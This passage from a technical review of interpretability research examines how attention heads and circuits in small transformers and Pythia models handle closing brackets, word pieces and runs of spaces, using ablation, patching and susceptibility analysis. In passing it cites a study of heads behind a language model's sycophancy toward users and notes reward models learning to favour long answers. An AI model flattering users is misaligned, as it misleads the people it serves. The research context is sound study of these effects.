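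The reason is that circuits for different tasks overlap. With the first method, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23%. Much of the overlap came from MLPs, which the small model lacks. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

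An ablation effect can be large and repeatable without being specific to the behavior being tested. Huang selected five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in the two halves. But the selected heads' extra effect on copying, compared with arithmetic, was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the extra effect did exceed that of random heads.

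A double dissociation is more convincing than a single specific effect. Suppose that removing three heads hurts function-call parentheses and spares those before multiple-choice options. The function-call predictions might simply be more fragile. If removing a different three heads does the reverse, fragility can't explain both results. The ideal pattern would look like this, with invented rises in loss:

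| Heads removed | Function-call "(" | Multiple-choice "(" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for function calls | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Predicted for multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Three random others | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) has a good design for this comparison. It ranks a language model's heads once by their sensitivity to the content of a reasoning problem and once by their sensitivity to its abstract form. It then removes the top heads from each ranking in increasing numbers, up to half of all heads. At each size, it also removes heads from outside both sets, using five random draws. Plotting the damage against the number of heads removed avoids relying on a cutoff of three heads.

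### Patching between contrast pairs

Ablation shows that a head matters for a group, and patching can show what information it carries. Patching needs pairs of contexts that differ in one token and call for different continuations. One pair for each kind of group might be:

| Group | First context and next token | Second context and next token | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiter | "the result (see below", then ")" | "the result [see below", then "]" | Type of open bracket |
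| Word-internal | el·im, then "inate" | cl·im, then "ate" | First piece of the word |
| Formatting | "She bought apples, pears", then "," | "She bought apples and pears", then "." | Whether the list has reached its last item |

The two contexts in each pair end in the same token, so the direct path from that token to the output is identical, and any difference in the model's output must come through an attention head. Before using a pair, researchers have to confirm that the tokenizer splits both texts into the same number of tokens. A common word such as "climate" may well be a single token, in which case the pair needs rarer words.

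Researchers then copy one head's output at a time from the first context into the second. Let $d$ be the logit of the first context's next token minus the logit of the second's. The share of the difference that head $h$ restores is

$$R_h = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{second}}}{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{second}}}.$$

If $d$ is 3.0 in the first context and −2.0 in the second, and patching the head's output from the first context into the second raises $d$ to 1.5, the head restores 3.5/5.0, or 70%, of the difference. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the head's output from the second context is enough to lower $d$ in the first. Researchers should patch each position separately, since a first-layer head may write information at an earlier position that a second-layer head then reads. They should average over many pairs and check whether the predicted heads restore the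 largest shares of the difference.

A pair can only reveal information that differs between its two contexts. Both contexts in the delimiter pair need a closing bracket, so a head that signals "close something" contributes equally to both and cancels out. Comparing "the result (see below" with "the result, see below" could reveal such a head. This comparison bears more directly on the delimiter category, which groups round and square brackets together, while the original pair tests a distinction within that category.

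### When heads cover for one another

A head can be part of a mechanism even if removing it alone changes nothing. Ji and colleagues give a minimal example, an output equal to $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two components. When both are 1, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either is set to zero, but drops to 0 if both are. Something similar happens in Pythia-1B, where removing all eight heads of the first layer together damages bracket prediction far more than the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Later layers can also compensate for a removed earlier head, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Baker and colleagues point out that this can hide a head's role from ablation.

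The model is small, with 120 pairs of heads and 560 triples, so researchers can remove every triple and rank the triples by excess damage. If the predicted triple ranks first, the 1/560 calculation applies directly and accounts for heads that compensate for each other. Testing all 65,536 subsets of heads on 1,000 contexts would take about 66 million forward passes, comparable to the roughly 40 million that *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives for computing the susceptibilities for one plot of this model.

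The reverse test is for sufficiency, which the faithfulness score of Marks and colleagues can measure, with the group's loss as the metric and the predicted heads as the circuit. If the loss is 1.0 in the intact model, 4.0 with every head's output replaced by its mean, and 1.9 with only the predicted heads left intact, the score is (4.0 − 1.9)/(4.0 − 1.0), or 70%. The score should be clearly lower on the controls. A second-layer head may need a first-layer head's output to attend to the right position, so a set that omits the first-layer head can fail the test even if it contains the head that writes the answer. Induction works this way, so it could serve as the positive control here too.

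Some real groups would fail the test even with joint ablation. If each of the 16 heads added 0.2 to the logit of the right token for every member of a group, the members would share one way of being predicted. But removing any three heads would lower the logit by 0.6, so the predicted triple would rank no higher than the rest. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies how a language model comes to flatter its users, suggests this can happen. Of 96 heads, 26 were selective for one of three kinds of sycophancy, and none were selective for the other two. Removing the ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of a full layer.

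A failed test is therefore evidence against the idea that a few dedicated heads handle the group, but not necessarily against the group itself. One follow-up is to remove more and more heads and check whether the group's loss rises faster than the controls'. Another, which Ji and colleagues used on brackets, is to remove chosen directions from the outputs of many components at once, with random directions as a control.

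### Changing the training data

Wang and Murfet intervene on training instead of on the finished model. They invert the table of susceptibilities to find the change in the training data that should produce a chosen shift in the heads' responses, a method they call patterning. In the simplest case, the target is one principal axis of the table, and they reweight the training tokens according to their position on that axis.

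They chose the second axis, which separates induction patterns from word ends. During training, they multiplied the loss on tokens below −2, at the induction end, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those between −2 and 0 got intermediate weights. They trained four copies of the small model under each condition and tracked two standard scores for the heads of the induction circuit. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier. The unweighted models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

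Training without induction tokens also somewhat changed the susceptibilities of word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters. All the reweighted models had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unweighted ones.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of each change. But a model that is never rewarded for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to do so, whatever method picked out the tokens. None of the four conditions masks the same number of tokens chosen at random, or tokens chosen by the simple string rule for induction patterns, so it is hard to say how much the susceptibilities contributed. The measurements also took about 7.7 billion forward passes, or 500 times the compute used to train the model.

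Wang and Murfet ran two further experiments on groups without a known circuit, but they edited the text by hand instead of using susceptibilities to choose the changes. In one, they reduced runs of spaces to a single space, and runs of spaces before a newline to a single newline. In a plot of the retrained model, the tokens from the spacing fin were spread along the body. In the other, they replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. A new fin of delimiters appeared, arranged by the number of delimiters before each token.

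These results show that the layout follows the data, as the theory predicts, but they don't identify the computation involved. Induction heads have a score that doesn't depend on susceptibilities. No comparable score exists for a delimiter or spacing mechanism, so the only sign that the new structure had formed was another susceptibility plot.

The most elaborate experiment uses small transformers that learn to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested. The training set leaves out strings with equal numbers of "(" and ")" in an invalid order, such as "))((". A model can classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting, so its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) devised this setting in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They found that ablating the heads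 that detect nesting violations makes models behave more like counters, while ablating heads that match the sign of each bracket makes them follow the nesting rule more. The result was the same whether they averaged the attention patterns or made them uniform.

Wang and Murfet measured how strongly 1,024 training strings affected the learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, in models that had learned each rule. Their theory is that training favours the less complex of two equally accurate solutions. Strings that raise the complexity of the nesting rule should therefore push models towards counting. These strings turned out to be nearly valid, with two extra closing parentheses at the end. The strings that affected counting models most had two more of one bracket than of the other. They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 new models on each version of the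 data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

High accuracy means that the models check nesting, so both changes went in the predicted direction. For the almost-nested strings the explanation also held, since the nesting solutions became more complex and the counting solutions barely changed in complexity. The almost-equal strings should have made counting more complex, but the complexity of both solutions fell, especially for nesting, so the behaviour changed as expected for a reason that Wang and Murfet had not predicted. They suggest that the changes were too large for a theory of infinitesimal ones. Likewise, an intervention could change a group's predictions in the expected direction for a reason other than the proposed mechanism. In *Patterning in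 Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the same cycle of measuring, reweighting and retraining to reward models, which score other models' answers and can learn to prefer long ones.

Reweighting the training loss could test whether two token groups share a computation, without a known circuit or a new score. For two clusters with the same next token, such as function-call and multiple-choice parentheses, researchers could train one model with zero loss weight on the first cluster and another with zero loss weight on both, then compare their losses on the first cluster. If the first model does much better, what it learned from the second cluster carries over to the first, which suggests that the two rely on a common computation. If it does no better, they probably need separate ones. Using a string rule to pick out function names would avoid most of the computation needed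 to get susceptibilities for the whole training set.

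## Do closing brackets have a mechanism that matches their group?

After induction, closing brackets have the strongest evidence for a known mechanism. In the 3-million-weight model, one axis of the susceptibilities picks out closing brackets and gives positive weight to heads that earlier ablations linked to bracket matching. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues mapped a circuit that chooses the right closing bracket. They did not compute susceptibilities, and the two results concern different models, so neither can confirm the other.

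### Bracket heads in the small model

Baker and colleagues found positive weights for five heads, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), on the third principal axis, which has closing brackets at its negative end. The axis's contribution to a susceptibility is the token's position on the axis times the head's weight, so for these heads and closing brackets it is negative. A negative contribution means expression, so on this axis the five heads help to predict closing brackets more than the other heads do.

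*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) had already connected these three heads to brackets in the same model. For each head, the researchers applied mean ablation on 100,000 text samples and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. A program then tried to classify each token, first as part of a repeated sequence, then as a closing bracket, and finally as part of a common phrase with or without a gap. A token counted as a closing bracket if it matched an earlier opening token and the text between them was properly nested.

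| Head | Share of the 1,000 tokens that close a bracket | What the head mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Brackets, quotation marks, Markdown asterisks |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | Word pairs such as "neither … nor", and one kind of quotation mark |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Much the same tokens as 1:5 |

The figure for 0:7 is probably too low, because many of the unexplained tokens were closing brackets that the program had missed or similar tokens, such as the spaces that end a heading in capitals. Heads 1:3 and 1:5 attend mainly to the opening token, which suggests a simple mechanism that finds the open bracket and raises the probability of the matching closing bracket. Head 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. The researchers removed one head at a time, so it is unclear whether 0:7 supplies something that 1:5 needs or works independently.

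The percentages describe the tokens that each head affects most, not how much a typical closing bracket depends on that head. They also don't show that any head tracks nesting, because a pair with no brackets inside it counts as properly nested.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues count quotation marks, asterisks, word pairs and questions ("Why … ?") as brackets, whereas the delimiter label covers only bracket characters. Head 1:3 mostly handles word pairs, so its ablation results don't explain why it has a positive weight on an axis that picks out ")". Head 1:5 is a much better match, but it also handles quotation marks and asterisks.

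### How surprising is the match?

Five heads chosen at random from 16 would include all three bracket heads 1.8% of the time (78 of 4,368 combinations). This assumes the list of bracket heads is complete. The program classified exactly three heads as bracket heads, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say 0:5 may also help predict closing brackets. If 0:5 is a fourth bracket head, a random five would include at least three of the four 6.3% of the time.

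Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, so the random heads should be drawn layer by layer too. That raises the chance from 1.8% to 2.7%, whichever layer the fifth head belongs to. Allowing for the three axes they interpreted raises it to about 8%. If head 1:3 is left out because it mostly handles word pairs, the chance that five random heads would include both 0:7 and 1:5 is 8.3%, before allowing for the number of axes.

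The same calculation gives a much stronger result for induction. The heads with positive weights on the second axis are exactly the five in the known induction circuit. Five heads chosen at random would have a one in 4,368 chance of matching the circuit, or one in 1,568 if the number chosen from each layer is fixed to match the circuit's. The circuit appeared on the second axis in all four training runs. For the other three runs, Baker and colleagues list the heads of the induction circuit but no bracket heads, so they report the bracket match for only one run.

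Head 1:4 also has a positive weight on the third axis, but its role there is unclear. In the ablations, it mattered for phrases such as "prevent … from", for the slash that comes later in a web address after "://", and for words after a quotation, such as "said". Baker and colleagues suggest that some of these could count as generalised brackets, since an early token calls for a later one. They also suggest that 1:4 may be responding to other tokens on the axis. But if "prevent … from" counts as a bracket, so does almost any phrase with a gap in it, and the claim that the mechanism matches the group becomes hard to disprove.

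They describe the third axis as only "somewhat related" to the bracket heads, a less clear match than the one between the second axis and the induction circuit. They also repeated the principal component analysis on each head's responses to whole datasets at many points in training. The second axis again separated the induction heads from the other second-layer heads, but the third did not pick out the bracket heads, since 0:7 was on the same side as the two induction heads. Responses to whole datasets could easily hide a pattern as specific as bracket matching, so this neither supports nor refutes the match.

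### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues chose bracket matching because the correct algorithm is known. It keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open, and closes the most recent one first. At every position, the algorithm gives the exact number of open brackets and the type of the most recent one, so researchers can check whether the network stores and uses the same information.

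Each input was the prefix "Brackets:" followed by nested brackets separated by spaces. Some inputs used two types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and others used four types up to 16 deep. Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the closing brackets. With four types, its most probable next token was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions where a bracket closes. In 77% of the errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which is also legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

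To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set the output of each of the model's 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs) to zero in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They then used attention patterns, direct effects on the output and patching along single connections to assign roles to 26 components:

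1. The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 encode the current token.
2. The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 update the record of open brackets.
3. Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read off which type of bracket has to close.
4. The MLP of layer 11 converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 shape the final prediction.

One third-stage head is in layer 14, after the fourth-stage MLP, so the stages describe roles rather than a strict order.

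They tested these roles on strings they had not used to build the account. For each kind of information, they fitted a small set of directions in the activations: 11 for the current token, 24 for the stack, 32 for position and 3 for the answer. For the 24 components that write this information, they kept only the part of the outputs that lay along those directions. This preserved 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket.

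Removing the stack directions from the components that write the stack lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the answer directions from 15 components that directly promote closing brackets lowered accuracy to 39.3%. These tests are much more specific than removing whole heads because they link the drop in accuracy to one kind of information.

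They also show why finding information in a model's activations isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. A linear probe (a simple model fitted to the activations) could recover the number of open brackets before the model had any training, with an R² of 0.864, where 1 is perfect. The distance to the latest open bracket became readable only during training, with R² rising from 0.034 to 0.684. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) similarly reports that two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket can carry readable information that they do not use.

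### What the comparison with loss geometry found

Ji and colleagues then asked whether the shape of the loss around the trained weights could identify the same components, a question close to the one about susceptibilities. Their main measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the model's predictions change as a component's weights move in each direction. They computed it for all 144 components at 154 checkpoints (saved stages of training), along with the effect of removing each component.

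Across components, the median correlation between changes in Fisher trace and changes in ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave almost the same result, 0.50. The correlation was also similar for the 26 circuit components (0.56) and the other 118 (0.49). The Fisher trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares, so it is a better guide to when effects change than to which components matter for brackets.

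A second measure counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained. It was more specific to each component, but changes in the count barely correlated with changes in the ablation effect for components inside the circuit (0.09, compared with 0.47 for those outside it). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components growing more important by strengthening directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged.

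These results do not settle how susceptibilities would do. Suppose that small random displacements move a component's weights, each with variance $r^2$, around a minimum of the average loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss for those weights, and $H_{xy}$ the same matrix for the loss on one token. Any linear change in the token's loss averages out, because a displacement and its opposite are equally likely. To leading order, the susceptibility is then

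$$\chi^C_{xy} \approx -\frac{r^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[H\,(H_{xy} - H)\big].$$

A component therefore expresses a token when the token's loss curves strongly in the same directions as the average loss. The Fisher trace sums curvature over all directions without measuring this overlap, so susceptibilities could single out the circuit even though the Fisher trace doesn't. Under the formula, a shared trend could also appear in the susceptibilities, since components with large $H$ will tend to have large susceptibilities for many tokens.

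### Closing brackets and quotes in other models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights kept at zero, to make the circuits easier to read. They then pruned each model to the few parts that a task needs. In the resulting circuit for closing a string, an early MLP turns the opening quotation mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quote and one for whether it is single or double. At later positions, an attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

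Head 1:5 in the small model may work similarly, since it attends to the opening token and affects quotation marks as well as brackets. But ablating the head and looking at its attention doesn't show that it has the separate signals that Gao and colleagues traced weight by weight.

A similar route appears in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026), which splits a model's weight matrices into smaller parts. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The attribution graph contains 158 parts, most of them specialised for closing delimiters. Attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 carries information from the opening bracket to "v". In one case, the model's probability shifted from ">" to other delimiters such as ")". This suggests that the model still had information that something was open but had lost the type, so "something must close" and "which bracket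 must close" may be partly separate signals.

Different models can use different components for the same task. *SMolLM* (2026) studies two small models that write molecules as strings, in which brackets have to match. Both models apply the same four attention heads eight times in a row. In the larger model, removing one head on the first pass increased bracket errors by 23 percentage points without affecting the other kinds of error. In the smaller model, the average increase over three training runs was 10 points, and the head responsible differed between runs. Researchers therefore can't use a list of bracket heads from one model to find the bracket heads in another.

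The architecture makes this worse for the two main cases. In Pythia-1B, ten of the 26 circuit components are MLPs, which update the stack and help turn it into an answer. The 3-million-weight model has no MLPs, so it must close brackets in some other way, perhaps without a stack. Ji and colleagues note that trained networks can solve bracket languages without stack-like attention, and the small models that Wang and Murfet trained to judge parentheses could succeed in training by counting.

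### Why the circuit and the group may not match

Ji and colleagues found their circuit by comparing the correct closing bracket with an incorrect one. As in the patching pair of round and square brackets, any signal that some bracket should close cancels out, which leaves only the *type* of bracket. The loss on a token includes both, and splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ell_{xy} = -\ln p(\text{some closing bracket} \mid x)\; -\; \ln p(y \mid x,\ \text{some closing bracket}).$$

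Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the next token being any closing bracket and, within that, 0.9 to the right one. The loss is 1.20 + 0.11 = 1.31, and 92% of it comes from timing, meaning the prediction of whether a bracket closes here. In ordinary prose, timing depends on grammar and meaning. In "the result (see below)", for example, the bracket closes because the aside is complete. A circuit for bracket type could be entirely correct and still explain little of the susceptibility of ")".

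The timing problem is very different on synthetic strings than on web text. Synthetic strings contain only brackets, and after most of them the model can legally open another. On web text, the opening bracket may be many words back, and a full stop or another word may be as likely as a closing bracket. Ji and colleagues did not identify the circuit on natural text, where their learning coefficients also agreed much less with ablation. The same 26 components may matter in both settings, but this needs testing.

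The delimiter label also includes closing brackets that have no opening bracket, as in a list marked "a)", "b)" and "c)" or the smiley ":)". The model can predict these from the previous character or the layout of the list. They have the same label and output vector as the bracket in "(see below)", but there is no reason to expect the same mechanism. This makes them a useful control. If their susceptibility vectors are close to those of matched brackets, the group probably reflects the token ")" more than bracket matching.

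An opening bracket has no partner earlier in the text, so a stack can't determine it, and the model has to predict it from a function name, the start of an aside or the next option in a list. The bracket heads and the Pythia-1B circuit therefore provide no evidence about the opening parentheses that Gordon and colleagues found in separate clusters for function calls and multiple-choice options, or about the opening half of the broad delimiter category.

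### Testing susceptibilities on the known circuit

The obvious next experiment is to compute susceptibilities for closing brackets in Pythia-1B and compare them with the circuit. It should cover all 144 components, since attention heads alone would miss the ten MLPs. Baker and colleagues spent around $5,000 on all 384 heads of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model at one checkpoint. The cost is roughly proportional to both the number of components and the size of the model, so this experiment might cost about $1,300.

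1. Collect closing brackets from the synthetic strings, from code and from prose, along with unmatched ones such as "a)". Add opening brackets, and other tokens from the same documents with similar losses.
2. Repeat the interventions on the brackets from code and prose. If removing the stack directions hurts matched brackets there but spares unmatched ones, the circuit also operates on natural text. Otherwise, researchers would have to find the natural-text circuit first.
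3. Compute the susceptibilities twice, once with the usual sampler and once with samples that stay close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's predictions. A covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the timing and type parts of the loss can each have their own susceptibility at almost no extra cost.
4. For each kind of token, rank the components in the same way as for the ablation test of the small model.

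The circuit contains all nine components of layer 0, so a ranking that always put layer 0 first would have nine of the circuit's 26 components at the top for any group of tokens, even commas. It is better to leave layer 0 out of the comparison, which leaves 17 circuit components among 135. A random set of 17 would contain about two of them on average, and six or more only about 0.9% of the time. The top 17 for closing brackets should also contain clearly more of them than the top 17 for commas, opening brackets or unmatched closing brackets.

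A successful ranking would validate the components, but the group's boundary also needs testing. Researchers could cluster the susceptibility vectors without using the labels, then remove the stack directions and measure how much the loss rises on each closing bracket. If bracket matching defines the group, the loss should rise much more for brackets inside the cluster than for those outside it, even among ")" tokens alone.

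Splitting the loss would help interpret a failure. If the type part recovers the circuit but the whole loss doesn't, susceptibilities can detect the mechanism, but the group mixes it with the separate problem of when to close a bracket. If neither part recovers the circuit, even on the synthetic strings where Ji and colleagues established it, susceptibilities would have missed a known mechanism.

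## What mechanisms could lie behind word-internal, spacing and formatting tokens?

Nobody has traced a circuit for word pieces, runs of spaces or punctuation, so there is nothing like the induction heads or the bracket circuit to compare these groups with. The susceptibility data suggest that word pieces may depend on heads that store common sequences, and runs of spaces on heads that respond to repetition. Formatting tokens probably have several unrelated mechanisms, because a model has to use very different information to predict a decimal point, the end of a sentence and a closing HTML tag.

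### Word pieces and word endings

Baker and colleagues interpret the small model's first principal axis, which separates word starts from word endings, as reflecting word segmentation, the problem of finding where words begin and end in a stream of tokens. They note that infants also have to solve this problem early in learning a language, so it makes sense that the strongest pattern in the data reflects it.

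Segmentation could explain the order of tokens on the first axis, but it doesn't explain why that axis dominates, because the heads' shared response appeared before words were sorted along it. At step 900, the axis already accounted for 98.81% of the variance, but Wang and colleagues found little sorting by category. Between steps 900 and 9,000, word starts moved towards the end that most heads express, and word endings moved towards the end that most heads suppress.

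The word-end label is also a poor guide to segmentation, because it includes whole words such as "the". Wang and colleagues found such function words about midway along the body of the plot, while endings like "ical" and "ify" lie closer to the suppressed end. This somewhat supports the segmentation reading, because tokens that only end a word lie further toward that end than tokens that also begin one.

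A better test would replace the label with a question that depends only on the context and the token: does y attach directly to the letters before it? As with closing brackets, the loss then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ell_{xy} = -\ln p(\text{attaches or not} \mid x)\; -\; \ln p(y \mid x,\ \text{attaches or not}).$$

The first part is the cost of predicting the boundary, and the second is the cost of choosing the token once the boundary is settled. With invented probabilities, the two parts can differ enormously:

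| Context and next token | Probability of the right boundary | Probability of y, given the boundary | Boundary loss | Choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wa·vel, then "ength" | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| a finished word, then the start of the next one | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.91 |

Each part has its own susceptibility. If the first axis reflects segmentation, the boundary part alone should order tokens roughly as the axis does. If the order comes mainly from the choice part, the axis has more to do with how the model picks particular words.

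Even a clear result would not identify a mechanism, because an axis on which all heads respond alike doesn't distinguish between them. The second axis is more useful here because it separates the induction circuit from the other eleven heads. On this axis, the circuit suppresses word endings and the other heads express them.

Those eleven include six second-layer heads, 1:0 to 1:5. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, whose ablations also identified the bracket heads, found that removing them mainly hurt the prediction of n-grams and skip n-grams. An n-gram is a common sequence of tokens, such as the pieces of a word, and a skip n-gram is a sequence with a gap, such as "neither … nor". These heads are the best candidates for completing words, but "n-gram head" is a broad description. It covers 1:3 and 1:5, which are also the second-layer bracket heads, because a pair of matching brackets is itself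 a skip n-gram. Of the six, only 1:0, 1:1 and 1:2 have no other documented speciality.

The timing loosely fits n-gram heads. The small model learns common token pairs in the first 900 steps and longer sequences in the next stage, and the word categories separate after step 900. If token pairs were enough to separate them, we would expect more separation by step 900. But the categories continue to separate in the stage after the model learns longer sequences, when the heads that record the previous token begin to form, so we can't attribute the separation to n-gram heads alone based on timing.

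### One mechanism or many memorised words?

Completing a word could be one mechanism applied to thousands of stored sequences. Without MLPs, the small model can complete "wa·vel" by adding up separate contributions. The current token "vel" raises the logits of several continuations directly, and a head that draws on "wa" or "tra" adds its own effect. With invented numbers:

| Source | Effect on the logit of "ength" | Effect on the logit of "ler" |
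|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "vel" | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Head drawing on "wa" | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Head drawing on "tra" | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total after wa·vel | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Total after tra·vel | 0.0 | 4.5 |

The model completes both "wavelength" and "traveller" correctly without ever representing either word as a unit. It uses the same operation for both but different stored associations. Whether word endings share a mechanism therefore depends on what counts as a mechanism. They could share the heads and the kind of path, while the particular weights that produce "ength" and "ler" have nothing in common.

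The exact decomposition of the small model's logits could test this. Such lookups would appear in the direct path and the single-head paths. If the model instead combined the pieces before choosing an ending, paths through two heads would matter more, as would the first-layer contributions to the second-layer heads' attention scores. Researchers should leave out words that appeared earlier in the text, because the induction circuit can finish those by copying.

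Ablation could then show whether different heads handle different words. For several thousand word endings, researchers could record which head's removal most hurts the prediction of each one, and check whether the same head matters when the word appears in other documents. If 1:0 reliably handles one set of words and 1:2 another, the group is a collection of stored sequences that happen to look alike in the susceptibility data. If the same few heads matter for nearly all of the words, the group has a common mechanism at the level of heads. Invented words could provide a third kind of evidence, because a lookup table has no entry for them. Any success in predicting where they end must come from more general cues, such as common endings.

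Work on larger models suggests a different candidate, in which early layers assemble word pieces into whole words. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an inner lexicon. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect, in which information about the individual tokens fades in early layers at the last piece of a word. But both effects occur after the model has read the last piece, too late to help predict it. Assembly at "ength", the last piece of "wavelength", could help the model predict the next word, so it is a better candidate for word starts than for word endings.

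Assembly could still matter partway through a long word. At "vel", a model could combine "wa" and "vel" into a representation of an unfinished word, then use it to predict "ength". To test this, researchers could patch activations at the second-to-last piece between words that share it, such as wa·vel and tra·vel, and check whether the predicted ending changes accordingly.

Pythia-14M provides little evidence about these mechanisms. None of the descriptions of its 510 clusters mentions ordinary endings such as "ical" or "ify". The closest descriptions cover special cases, such as the hyphen after "anti", the letters of words spelled out with spaces between them, and fragments of encoded data. In a sample of 30 tokens from the large cluster of prepositions, the tokens that don't fit include "ed" inside "aqueduct" and "ly" in "aptly".

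There are at least two possible reasons for the gap. Pythia's vocabulary has about ten times as many tokens as the small model's, so more words are single tokens and there are fewer pieces to group. The clustering also removes the response that all heads share before it measures distances, and in the small model that response gives the clearest separation between word starts and word endings. Gordon and colleagues' clusters don't show that word-internal tokens form a group in Pythia. The evidence for this group comes almost entirely from the small model and its hand-written labels.

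### Runs of spaces

The spacing fin, formed by spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, is more distinctive than the word groups. Wang and colleagues plotted about 42,000 spacing tokens. Tokens nearer the fin's outer edge tend to have more spacing tokens before them, and some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces, up to 665.

The fin develops gradually. Near the start of training, spacing tokens are spread evenly along the body. Around step 1,000, their average susceptibility starts to fall in both layers, which moves them towards the end of the body that most heads express. A clump breaks away by step 9,000 and rejoins the body by step 17,500, at the region of ordinary spaces. By the end of training, it also touches a region of newlines. The connection to ordinary spaces is easy to understand, because a space after one other space is similar to a space after a word. Wang and colleagues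 call the connection to newlines more subtle and don't explain it.

The abstract describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens", but the main text is more cautious. It suggests that the model develops a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, and says that a complete mechanistic explanation is missing. This caution is justified, because tokens can be ordered by number without a mechanism that counts them.

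A token that follows 600 spaces has at least 600 tokens of context. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to increase with context length, especially for some second-layer heads, so part of the ordering in the fin could reflect position in the document. Comparing runs of spaces of different lengths at the same position would remove this effect.

A head could also respond to the length of a run by averaging over the context. Suppose that a head gives each spacing token four times as much weight as any other token, in a context of 100 tokens. If there are s spacing tokens, they receive 4s/(100 + 3s) of its attention:

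| Context of 100 tokens | Spaces in the final run | Spaces in total | Attention to spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One space at the end | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Five spaces at the end | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Twenty spaces at the end | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Twenty spaces scattered, with one at the end | 1 | 20 | 50% |

The attention rises smoothly with the length of the run, so the head's contribution would too, even though the head never computes where the run began. The last two rows can be used to test for this, because a head that averages treats the scattered spaces like the run, whereas a mechanism that measures runs treats them like a single space. If the susceptibility vectors for these two contexts were close, the fin would reflect how many spaces the text contains.

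The induction circuit is another candidate. The labelling rule for induction patterns excludes the space and the newline because they are so common, so no ordinary run of spaces can be labelled an induction pattern, but the circuit might still respond to one. Inside a run, the heads that record the previous token mark almost every position as following a space. An induction head at the latest space would attend to these positions and copy the token there, which is another space. A longer run gives the head more positions to copy from, so the prediction could strengthen with length.

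The clump of spacing tokens had separated by step 9,000, roughly when the model's previous-token heads had formed and its induction heads were beginning to form. That is consistent with this explanation, but many other things changed at the same time. The models that Wang and Murfet trained without the induction end of the second axis offer a much better test, since they almost entirely lacked induction heads. The circuit would be a likely cause if the fin failed to form in those models or lost its ordering, but this explanation would be wrong if the fin formed normally.

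In another of their experiments, long runs of closing curly brackets produced a fin of delimiters, which suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to spaces. Both averaging and induction would work for runs of any token. A model could also learn a separate response for each kind of run. One could test this by ablating the heads that matter most for runs of spaces and measuring the effect on runs of brackets.

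### Does the model count exactly?

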